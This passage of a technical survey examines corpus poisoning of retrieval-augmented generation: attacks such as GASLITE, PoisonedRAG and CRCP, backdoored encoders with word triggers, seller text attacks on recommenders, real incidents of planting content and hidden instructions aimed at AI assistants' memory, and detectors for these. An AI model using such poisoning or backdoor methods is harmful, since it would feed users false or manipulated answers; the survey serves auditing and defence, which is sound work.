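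‖q̄‖² = average of qᵢ · qⱼ over all pairs

Suppose queries about one film series have an average similarity of 0.64 to one another. A single planted document can then have an average similarity of 0.8 to them, which may well beat the tenth-best genuine result. If the queries are on mixed subjects and their average similarity is 0.09, no document can average more than 0.3 across them, and the genuine results for each query will usually score higher.

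In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) built an attack called GASLITE around this average. The attacker needs sample queries and, in their experiments, the encoder's weights, but doesn't need to see the corpus. The weights are often public. MiniLM, one of the encoders they attacked, had been downloaded more than 300 million times by early 2025.

A planted passage has to be retrieved and then influence the person or language model that reads it. Each GASLITE passage therefore starts with the attacker's message and continues with words chosen only for their effect on the passage's vector. To test both steps, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into Open WebUI, a chat application that uses MiniLM for retrieval, and added ten passages containing a hostile description of Harry. They asked 20 questions about him.

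For 65% of the questions, a planted passage was among the three chunks passed to the language model, and 35% of the answers turned negative. When the researchers planted the hostile message without the extra words, it was retrieved for 5% of the questions and changed none of the answers. These percentages are rough because the test used only 20 questions. But the attack wasn't tailored to this system, since the researchers had written the passages using queries from a different dataset.

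### One question, one topic or every query

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues showed that a few dozen planted passages could reach the top results for a large share of all queries. They grouped sample queries into clusters and wrote one passage for each cluster. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the attack on a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. With 50 planted passages, at least one reached the top 20 for 99% of unseen questions when the encoder was Contriever, but for only 7% when it was DPR, another early encoder. (The original figures were 99% and 19%.)

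The rerun confirmed most of the original findings. The one large exception was a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, for which a single passage succeeded for 48% of questions, compared with 0.5% in the original report. Li and colleagues suspect the original figure was a typo. They also found that passages written for one encoder worked poorly against others, so an attacker who guesses the wrong encoder may achieve little.

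PoisonedRAG, published in 2025, targets individual questions in retrieval-augmented generation. The planted text includes the question, which brings the text's vector close to the query's, and content that leads the language model to a false answer.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested targets of different breadth on nine encoders, using MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages.

| Target | Passages planted | Result |
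|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | First place for every question tested, with all nine encoders |
| One topic, such as Harry Potter | 10 | Top ten for over half of unseen queries on the topic, with six of the nine |
| All queries | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen queries, with most encoders |

The topic attack is probably the most realistic threat. Attackers rarely know the exact wording of a question, but someone spreading rumours about a public figure can guess what people will ask. An operator who inspected a random sample would almost certainly miss ten planted passages among 8.8 million, or about one in 880,000.

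Newer encoders weren't clearly safer. Qwen3-Embedding's smallest version was about as vulnerable to topic attacks as the average of the nine encoders, and Stella, a larger encoder, was only slightly more resistant.

An auditor can estimate exposure to planted documents without writing any attack text. Ben-Tov and Sharif added the average query vector to the index, simulating a passage that matched it perfectly, and counted how often it reached the top ten results. In topic attacks with ten passages, their GASLITE attack achieved most of the success of these ideal vectors. The calculation needs only stored vectors and sample queries, so an operator can run it on several encoders before choosing one.

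### Why some encoders are easier to manipulate

Ben-Tov and Sharif link the success of planted passages partly to the similarity measure, because a longer vector can raise a dot product but not a cosine similarity. With the dot product and a query vector of length 1, a genuine document with length 1 and cosine 0.9 scores 0.9, while a planted document with length 4 and a cosine of only 0.3 scores 1.2. Encoders that used the dot product were more vulnerable overall, and successful planted passages had unusually long vectors. With Contriever, GASLITE passages scored 3.45 on average against their target question, while passages that just repeated the question scored 1.41.

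Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes the advantage that long vectors have under dot-product scoring, but it may also change the ranking of genuine documents if the encoder learned to use length. Some dot-product encoders were more exposed than others. Long vectors were harder to produce with one model based on MPNet, and Ben-Tov and Sharif don't know why.

An encoder also seems easier to attack when its vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. If vectors of 768 numbers were spread evenly, two random ones would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. In the single-question tests, the average similarity between a search query and an unrelated hostile statement was 0.02 with MiniLM but 0.69 with E5, which was also consistently easier to attack.

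This is probably because queries in a narrow cone are close to their average, so fewer planted documents can cover them. But crowding also raises the scores of the genuine documents that a planted document must outrank, so high similarity alone can't explain the result. Only five of the nine encoders use cosine similarity, and Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a correlation that needs more testing.

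The spread of the targeted queries is the best understood of these factors, because its effect follows from the formula for ‖q̄‖². Attacks on narrow topics succeeded more often and needed fewer passages than attacks on diverse queries. A retrieval system whose documents and queries concern a single subject, such as one medical condition, may therefore be easier to poison than a general search engine.

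### Hubs

A document that appears in the results of many unrelated queries is called a hub. An auditor can look for hubs by running a large set of queries and counting how often each document appears. If 1,000 queries return 10 results each from a corpus of 10,000 documents, each document appears once on average. If the results were random, only about one document in the corpus would appear seven times or more, so a document that appears 300 times, in 30% of the result lists, stands out.

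A document that many queries return wasn't necessarily planted. A general help page may answer many questions, and high-dimensional embedding spaces naturally tend to contain some hubs, which are documents close to many queries. The auditor has to read the document and check whether it's relevant to the queries that return it.

A low count does not prove that a document is genuine. If 10 of the 1,000 queries are about a certain politician and a planted document appears for seven of them, its count is only seven, even though it appears for 70% of the queries the attacker cares about. A document planted to target one question might appear only once. The count therefore works best for detecting attacks on all queries, which are also the hardest to carry out. To find attacks on a single topic, the auditor would have to count separately within each topic.

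Attackers can also imitate the vectors of genuine documents. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of users' queries. It picks the most central documents in the corpus, because these should affect many queries, and generates nonsense text with nearly the same vectors. Each nonsense document took less than two minutes to produce. The aim is to push useful results down the ranking so that readers find gibberish at the top.

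### Which attacks survive chunking and reranking

Many tests of poisoning have let the retriever search whole documents and passed its results straight to the language model, skipping the chunking and reranking that real systems often use. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks with and without these steps, on three question sets and six language models. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's chosen answer.

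| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP, designed for the full pipeline | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Chunking hurts the older attacks because their effect on the vector depends on the whole document. Nie and colleagues measured the damage with a retention rate:

(similarity of the best chunk to the query) / (similarity of the whole document to the query)

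With chunks of 128 characters, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, so its best chunk typically lost about two-thirds of the original similarity. The reranker then removes much of what remains. It ranks text higher when it directly answers the question, so a passage that scores well only on vector similarity tends to drop out.

CRCP, the team's own attack, withstands chunking and reranking because each part of its text makes sense alone and appears to answer the question. Its main setting assumes that the attacker has a reranker similar to the operator's. The figures for older attacks were low because their designers hadn't planned for these steps, so an operator shouldn't rely on them to stop an attacker who has.

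The drop may also be smaller in practice than in the table. The largest chunks in the study were 512 characters, or roughly 80 to 100 words. Many operators use longer chunks, which would leave more planted documents intact. Very small chunks weakened CRCP too, and its success rate fell to about 70% in some tests.

Some of the study's figures are hard to interpret. With GPT-4o and no reranker, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for 88% of one question set, but the correct answer also appeared in 33% of responses. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers, and those responses might not have misled a reader. The paper also concludes that CRCP depends most on its reranker component, but in its results, removing the component that keeps the text coherent causes a larger drop.

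Nie and colleagues didn't test GASLITE. Its passages survived chunking in Open WebUI, which often merged them with ordinary text from the books. A reranker might still demote them, because most of each passage is a string of loosely related words.

### Encoders altered before installation

Training a retriever is expensive, so many operators download one. A tampered download may contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied this threat in agentic search, where a language model sends several queries in turn and decides when it has enough evidence to answer. The attacker controls only the encoder, not the operator's documents or language model.

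They trained altered versions of two encoders, E5 and Contriever, with three triggers: the words "author" and "how" and the symbols "##". When a question contained the trigger, the retriever ranked irrelevant passages above useful ones. They measured answer quality with token F1 on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The table gives four of the twelve combinations of encoder, trigger and dataset.

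| Questions, encoder and trigger | Original encoder | Altered, no trigger | Altered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5, "author" | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever, "##" | 51.0 | 52.9 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5, "##" | 72.2 | 71.2 | 52.4 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever, "how" | 70.3 | 70.2 | 51.2 |

Across all twelve, F1 on questions without the trigger changed by at most 1.92 points, and the largest change was an improvement. Adding the trigger cut F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

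An ordinary benchmark misses this because it averages over questions that rarely contain the trigger. If a share s of the questions contains it, the score changes by

(1 − s) × (change without trigger) + s × (change with trigger)

The altered E5 scored about 16 points lower than the original on TriviaQA questions that naturally contain the word "author", but only eight questions in one sample of 1,000 contained it. Those eight would lower the average by about 0.13 points, far less than the harmless variation between versions. A trigger like "##" might not occur in the benchmark at all. The operator may also have no untampered copy to compare with, and so no way to know what the score should have been.

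A backdoor triggered by a common word is easier to notice but also more harmful, because people set it off by accident. Xu and colleagues tested 90 unmodified questions containing "author", such as ones asking who wrote a book. F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original encoders. They also describe an earlier backdoor, BaD-DPR, that activates on natural grammatical errors. Such a trigger could give worse results to people writing in a second language, even if no one targeted them individually.

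Another version of the backdoor promotes one existing document. The team tested it with an article on Pavia Cathedral, which is unrelated to most of the questions. When the trigger was present, the article ranked in the top three results in every round of searching for at least 99.8% of questions, even as the language model changed its queries. An attacker could instead promote a favourable product review, and the operator would find nothing wrong with the document itself.

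Without the trigger, the article still appeared for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions, compared with none for the original encoders. The language model's own queries may sometimes have included the trigger word. Whatever the cause, counting hubs could reveal anomalies like an article on an Italian cathedral appearing for so many unrelated questions.

A third version wastes the operator's money by returning passages that make the language model keep searching. At its strongest setting, it increased the average number of searches by 78% to 88% and response time by 80% to 126%, and made the answers worse.

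### Planted text in recommenders

Attackers traditionally manipulate recommenders by creating fake users or ratings. Sharma and colleagues' audit of matrix factorisation showed how exposed some users are to strangers' ratings. Recommenders built on language models also use titles and descriptions, which sellers write.

A seller can try to raise a listing's rank by rewording it. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that add sentences such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to a description. It also describes backdoors in which a phrase in an item's text makes the system recommend the item regardless of a user's tastes.

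There is modest evidence that rewording an item's text is enough to manipulate recommendations. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) trained recommenders on data in which some unpopular items had altered titles, and found small but noticeable changes in the recommendations. The researchers also combined the text attacks with fake user activity to compare them fairly with stronger attacks. The system sometimes recommended the unpopular items even without an attack, because their text matched a user's interests, so an auditor needs to know how often this happens before attributing a change to manipulation.

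*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) says that text attacks require few resources and often carry over from one recommender to another, but describes research on them as preliminary. These laboratory results don't show how often sellers' attacks succeed on a commercial platform.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Companies plant text to influence AI answers. The *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报, 2026), in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* ("The information contest behind an AI recommendation"), investigated a Chinese trade that journalists had exposed in March 2026. Firms published fake reviews in bulk and invented experts so that AI services would mention their clients. In one case, AI platforms recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist. The newspaper found that the trade was still operating months later and that sellers now described it in terms such as "source management". To test their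 work, they ask an AI service the same question before and after publication and check whether the client's brand appears.

*GEOHunter* (2026) mapped one operation of this kind and traced its articles into the references and text of AI answers. This tracing provides stronger evidence than a suspicious answer alone because it connects the answer to whoever produced the source. An AI service can repeat a claim from an article that no person has read, whereas older search spam had to persuade someone to open a page.

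*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test on live AI search services. Researchers invented ten harmless topics and published a post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. They then put three queries per topic to ten services every day for a week. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited one of the planted pages and 28.8% repeated a distinctive detail from them. DeepSeek cited none of the pages. Southern (2026) appears to cover the same experiment in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reporting that four tools focused on the English-language web cited one invented concept, while most of the other topics failed.

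These results provide little evidence about embeddings. The topics were fictitious, so the planted pages had almost no competition, and retrieving them was correct. The services failed by presenting unsupported claims from a few new posts as fact. Promoting a false claim about a well-known product would require outranking thousands of genuine pages. In a simulation of that test, GASLITE raised an invented phone brand from 0% to 76% of top-ten lists, but it used a known encoder and only about 200 purpose-written competing passages alongside the MS MARCO corpus.

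Attackers can sometimes plant content on websites they don't own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites earlier research that found around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political queries came from user-posted content. Google has since extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

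No public incident appears to involve a backdoored retriever or passages optimised against a particular encoder. This may be because ordinary promotional writing already works, or because nobody has examined the vectors closely enough.

Some manipulation bypasses retrieval entirely. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that carry hidden instructions, meant to make a user's AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source when the user clicks. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Because the prompts target the assistant's memory, an audit of a search engine's embeddings would not detect them.

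## Detecting planted documents and altered retrieval models

An operator can look for planted documents at upload, in regular scans of the corpus, or when a search returns them. Each detector relies on a trait that planted text tends to have, such as appearing for unrelated queries or containing improbable words. Published detection rates are often above 90%, but planted documents are rare, so false alarms matter just as much. If 100 of every 100,000 retrieved documents are planted, a filter that catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would remove 97 planted documents and 4,995 genuine ones.

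### Documents that appear for too many queries

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner that looks for hubs. It runs 10,000 queries, records the top 20 results for each, and gives more weight to high positions and close matches. It then scores each document by roughly

z = (h − median) / MAD

where h is how often the document appears, after weighting, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, a typical document's distance from the median. A few extreme hubs would inflate an ordinary average and standard deviation, but they barely move the median.

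The scanner also groups the queries into C clusters and measures how widely a document's appearances are spread across them:

spread = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C

Here p_c is the share of the document's appearances that come from cluster c. The result is 1 if all clusters contribute equally and 0 if only one contributes. Planted hubs aimed at all queries scored 0.92, while those aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

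In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs. The top 20 included all ten, along with ten false alarms. In a collection of about 5,000 financial texts, the top five items were the five planted hubs. With so few hubs, missing one changes the detection rate by 10 or 20 percentage points. The team also optimised the hub vectors directly, and an attacker who has to write actual text may not be able to produce such extreme vectors.

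Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to find. When ten of them were mixed with 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries, the top ten alerts included none of the planted ones. A scan using only queries on the targeted topic found all ten. But an auditor who scanned 100 topics separately, with ten alerts per topic, would have to read up to 1,000 documents.

To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages without planting anything. No passage scored above 10, whereas the planted hubs had scored 13 to 17, so the team suggests investigating anything above 10. But the hub scores came from the small collections. With 10,000 queries and 20 results each, a document appears in the results about 40 times on average in a collection of 5,000 and 0.2 times in a collection of a million. The scores may therefore not be comparable, and the team didn't plant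 hubs in the large corpus.

The method also relies on planted documents being unusual. Its AUC was 1.00 when they made up at most 2% of a collection. At 10%, the AUC averaged 0.92 and fell to 0.76 for computer code.

### Improbable words that drive similarity

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, check each retrieved document for odd words added to raise its similarity to the query:

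1. GMTP measures how strongly each token affects the similarity score, using the gradient ‖∂s(q, d)/∂e_t‖, where e_t is the token's input vector. It keeps up to ten tokens with the largest values.
2. It hides each of these tokens in turn, and the language model BERT estimates the probability of the original token in that position.
3. It averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the document if the result is less than a tenth of the average for documents known to be relevant.

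The older approach filters out text with high perplexity. The table shows the share of retrieved planted documents that each method removed, across two encoders and three question sets.

| Attack | GMTP | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, with optimised words added | 99–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Phantom, aimed at queries containing "iPhone" | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding, which favours natural-sounding text | 97–100% | 2–87% |

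GMTP wrongly removed 2% to 5% of legitimate documents, but retrieval quality fell by more than those percentages suggest. With Contriever on MS MARCO and no attack, NDCG@10 fell from 0.515 to 0.386. Removing 5% of documents at random would lower the score much less, so the filter probably removes relevant documents more often than others. Relevant documents may contain the rare names and technical terms that users search for, and BERT would also predict those poorly.

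GMTP relies on planted documents containing unnatural words. When the attacker optimised only one token in each PoisonedRAG document, GMTP removed just 50% to 70% of the planted documents that the search returned. Kim and colleagues didn't test false documents written entirely in natural language, but they expect GMTP to perform poorly on them. GMTP uses gradients that an operator can't compute without the encoder's weights, so it doesn't work with commercial encoders that return only vectors.

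### Splitting and masking documents

If a document ranks highly because of a short piece of added text, its rank should drop when that text is isolated or hidden. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) presents two defences based on this idea.

RAGPart splits each document into, say, five fragments and embeds them separately. It then averages the vectors within each set of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document. It runs ten searches, one for each set, and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists.

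Suppose the attacker's text affects two of the five fragments. Nine of the ten sets include at least one affected fragment, but only three include both. If averaging an affected fragment with two clean ones weakens it enough, the planted document should rank high in only three of the ten searches. Joining the fragments' text before embedding removes this protection, because the attacker's words can then influence the whole vector.

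RAGMask hides a few tokens at a time in the retrieved documents and measures the similarity again. If the similarity falls by more than a set amount, it deletes those tokens. Finally, it reranks the cleaned documents.

The team took documents unrelated to a question and added text so that a search for the question would return them. They tested four encoders on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, and on a set of financial questions. Without a defence, at least one planted document appeared in the results for 10% to 95% of questions, depending on the encoder and attack. Either defence reduced this to between 0% and 15%. Both defences also worked when the added text was natural, such as the question itself, which perplexity filters couldn't distinguish from genuine text.

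Ordinary searches performed much worse. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions queries for which the search found at least one relevant document when there was no attack.

| Encoder | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78 | 54–55 | 69 |
| ANCE | 55 | 18–20 | 35 |
| Multilingual E5 | 94 | 65–76 | 80 |
| GTE-large | 69 | 32–49 | 59 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues say that RAGPart and RAGMask both preserve retrieval quality, but RAGPart lost about two-thirds of ANCE's successful searches. RAGMask's retrieval-quality figures come from hiding one token at a time, whereas the main attack tests hid ten. A separate test on the financial questions used the same settings to measure both attack success and ordinary search success. With a strict threshold, attack success fell from 95% to 7% and ordinary success from 74% to 66%. A looser threshold kept ordinary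 success at 73% but let 28% of attacks through.

Neither method flags documents for review, so neither has a false-alarm rate. They can't stop a false document that genuinely matches the question. A passage claiming that Mount Everest is in Spain is about as close to a question about the mountain's location as a correct passage is, and hiding parts of it won't show that the claim is false.

### Distance from the rest of the corpus

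Another idea is that planted documents might be far from everything else. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) measured each document's distance from the average vector of the corpus:

distance = 1 − cos(e, ē)

where e is the document's vector and ē is the average. On Wikipedia articles, the best F1 was 0.182. On posts from a computer-security forum, it was 0.014, so this signal is close to useless there. Planted text about bypassing a login looks ordinary among thousands of genuine posts about logins. Some attackers also imitate the most central documents in a corpus, which would defeat this check completely.

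The share of a document's appearances that came from sensitive queries was a more useful signal, with an F1 of 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the forum. At one false alarm per 10,000, it detected 67% of planted documents on Wikipedia and 17% on the forum. However, the auditor has to choose the sensitive queries in advance, and a genuine article on a sensitive subject would also appear mostly for those queries. Thornton describes all these detection results as exploratory.

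The same paper tested whether adding keyword search makes attacks harder. The combined score is

score = α v + (1 − α) b

where v is the vector similarity and b is the BM25 keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. The attack needed two planted documents to appear together in the top five results. With vector search alone, this happened in 19 of 50 attempts. With combined search, it never happened, whether the vector score had a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The attacker had optimised the documents' vectors without matching the words of the query.

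When the attacker optimised for both scores, both documents appeared in all 25 attempts. Thornton emphasises a lower success rate of 20% to 44%, which counts an attack as successful only if its documents also stayed out of the results for ordinary queries. The original attack on vector search succeeded 38% of the time, or 6% by this stricter measure. The adapted attack also faced only 2,000 competing documents, compared with 67,941 in the original test, so it isn't clear how much harder combined search makes an adapted attack.

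Combined search also failed to keep the original attack's documents out of the results in a 2,000-article sample of Wikipedia. PoisonedRAG might get past it without adaptation, since its planted text includes the question and so matches the keywords. Thornton didn't measure the effect on ordinary search quality.

### Suspicious agreement between results

Attackers often plant several documents that support the same false answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a detector that checks for this agreement just before the language model answers. TRACE finds the words in each retrieved document that most affect how likely the model is to output "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential phrase recurs across documents, TRACE repeats the analysis with that phrase as the target and raises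 an alert if influential words still recur.

In a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. It also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer in 81% of cases, which would help an investigator find the source.

Genuine documents also agree with each other, especially when the answer is well established. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. The attack tests also favoured the detector, because the attacker planted five documents per question and the system retrieved five. In the balanced setting, a phrase had to recur in at least four documents to trigger an alert, so one or two planted documents alone couldn't trigger one.

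### What a check at upload can miss

Ideally, a system would reject planted documents at upload, before any user sees them. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) examines filters that reject a new document if it would appear for too many sample queries. Such filters can stop broad hubs. Pathak and Sharma asked whether any similar filter could detect a coordinated group of uploads that are individually unremarkable but together dominate the results for one question.

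They trained a classifier on many measurements that a filter could compute from the new vectors and the sample queries. It perfectly separated the coordinated uploads from ordinary ones, including real documents on niche topics (AUC 1.00). But it did about as well as chance against simulated legitimate uploads (AUC 0.46). They made these by moving the vectors of groups of real documents on one topic to the kind of location the coordinated uploads occupied. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms overall, the classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the simulated legitimate uploads.

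A general result explains why a better classifier wouldn't help. For any test that sees only the uploads and the sample queries,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(A, B)

where A and B are the distributions of attacks and legitimate uploads. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If attackers can make their uploads look like legitimate ones, a filter can catch more attacks only by rejecting more legitimate documents.

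Real uploads may not overlap with attacks this much. The researchers constructed the matching uploads themselves, and the classifier handled the real niche topics well. An operator whose genuine documents never land in those regions could block uploads there with little harm. But documents about a new product or a newly discovered disease might well land there, and a filter would then keep out information people need.

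When a document is uploaded, a filter has no data on who will search for it. Pathak and Sharma therefore tested a check that runs after people have started searching. It flags recent documents that dominate the results for one question but rarely appear for others, whereas a legitimate new topic tends to attract a range of queries. In a test with 300 targeted questions and 300 legitimate new topics, it caught every attack with 1% false alarms. It would be weaker for questions that many people ask, or once the planted documents were no longer recent.

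Upload filters still help against broad hubs, but they can't replace monitoring live searches. Checking who uploaded a document could also help, because the limit applies only to filters based on document vectors.

### Checking an encoder for backdoors

Document filters offer little protection against a tampered encoder, because the encoder can promote a genuine document. GMTP, for example, checks for improbable words and would find none in an ordinary encyclopedia article.

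Counting hubs might still expose a promoted document like the Pavia Cathedral article, but only if the auditor uses real queries. The hub detector's tests used stored document vectors for half the queries and cluster centres for the other half. No query text went through the encoder, so a trigger in a query couldn't take effect.

An auditor could also search for the trigger by adding the same word to 100 ordinary questions and comparing the top ten results before and after. A backdoor that hides useful passages would replace most of the results for nearly every question, while one that promotes a document would keep adding the same document. Some harmless words, such as "insulin", would also change the results because they change what a question is about. Running the same test on an unrelated encoder would help separate these words from triggers.

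For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this scan takes 3 million query embeddings, about a third as many as indexing MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. Testing every ordered pair of tokens would take 90 billion embeddings. The scan would also miss triggers such as a type of grammatical error, so a clean result rules out only simple triggers.

If the publisher provides a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, the operator can use it to confirm that nobody altered the encoder after its release. This check won't detect a backdoor that the publisher trained into the encoder, either deliberately or by unknowingly using tampered training data.

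### Whether decomposition helps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could help detect both planted documents and altered retrieval models. A planted passage might activate features unrelated to its content, and a backdoor trigger might activate a feature that almost no other input activates. The SAE studies of embeddings in the earlier sections used ordinary texts and user histories, so they don't test either idea.

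In a related experiment, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*) looked for poisoned documents in a language model's training data. They built small language models that must pass some of their internal vectors through a sparse code, which gives the models built-in features without a separately trained SAE. They inserted the trigger "deploy" and the target word "confidential" at 1,024 places in the training text, trained a model on it, and then tried to find 100 of the poisoned documents among 12,800 clean ones.

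The experiment ranked the documents by similarity to an example that triggered the learned behaviour, and separately by similarity to a random example that didn't, using the model's raw activations, SAE features and the built-in features. With all three, the top 100 included more poisoned documents for the triggering examples than for the random ones, but precision was low. The built-in features performed about as well as the SAE's. Their stated advantage over raw activations is that they need less storage and less computation for search, so the experiment gives little reason to think that decomposing activations into features makes poisoned documents easier to find.

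The paper gives the share of poisoned documents as about 0.078%, but 100 out of 12,900 is 0.78%. Picking 100 documents at random would therefore find 0.78 poisoned ones on average, ten times as many as the stated rate implies. Comparing the results with 0.078% overstates how well the methods worked.

The setting also differs from corpus poisoning because the poisoned documents changed the language model during training, whereas a document planted in a search corpus leaves the encoder unchanged and only competes for a place in the results. The experiment is closer to finding the training data behind a backdoored encoder, but Mack and colleagues started with an example of the trigger taking effect, which an auditor of a suspicious encoder usually lacks.

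Superposition may help explain why planted passages work at all. One explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, is that they exploit interference between features whose directions overlap. Suppose an encoder has these directions for three concepts:

flu = (1, 0), tax = (0.6, 0.8), opera = (0.6, −0.8)

A passage about tax and opera has the vector (1.2, 0), the sum of those two directions. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (1, 0), the same as the vector of a question about flu. The passage would therefore tie for first place in the results for that question without mentioning flu. Real encoders have many more coordinates and smaller overlaps, so an attacker would probably need to combine many words. The strings of loosely related words in GASLITE passages are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

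An SAE could fail in the same way. It can reconstruct (1.2, 0) exactly from either "tax" and "opera" together or "flu" alone, and its training favours fewer active features, so an auditor who read only the features would conclude that the passage was about flu. Reading the text or searching it for "flu" would expose the mistake. Before relying on an SAE to find planted documents, an auditor could add some to a test copy of the corpus and check whether the features match the passages' content.
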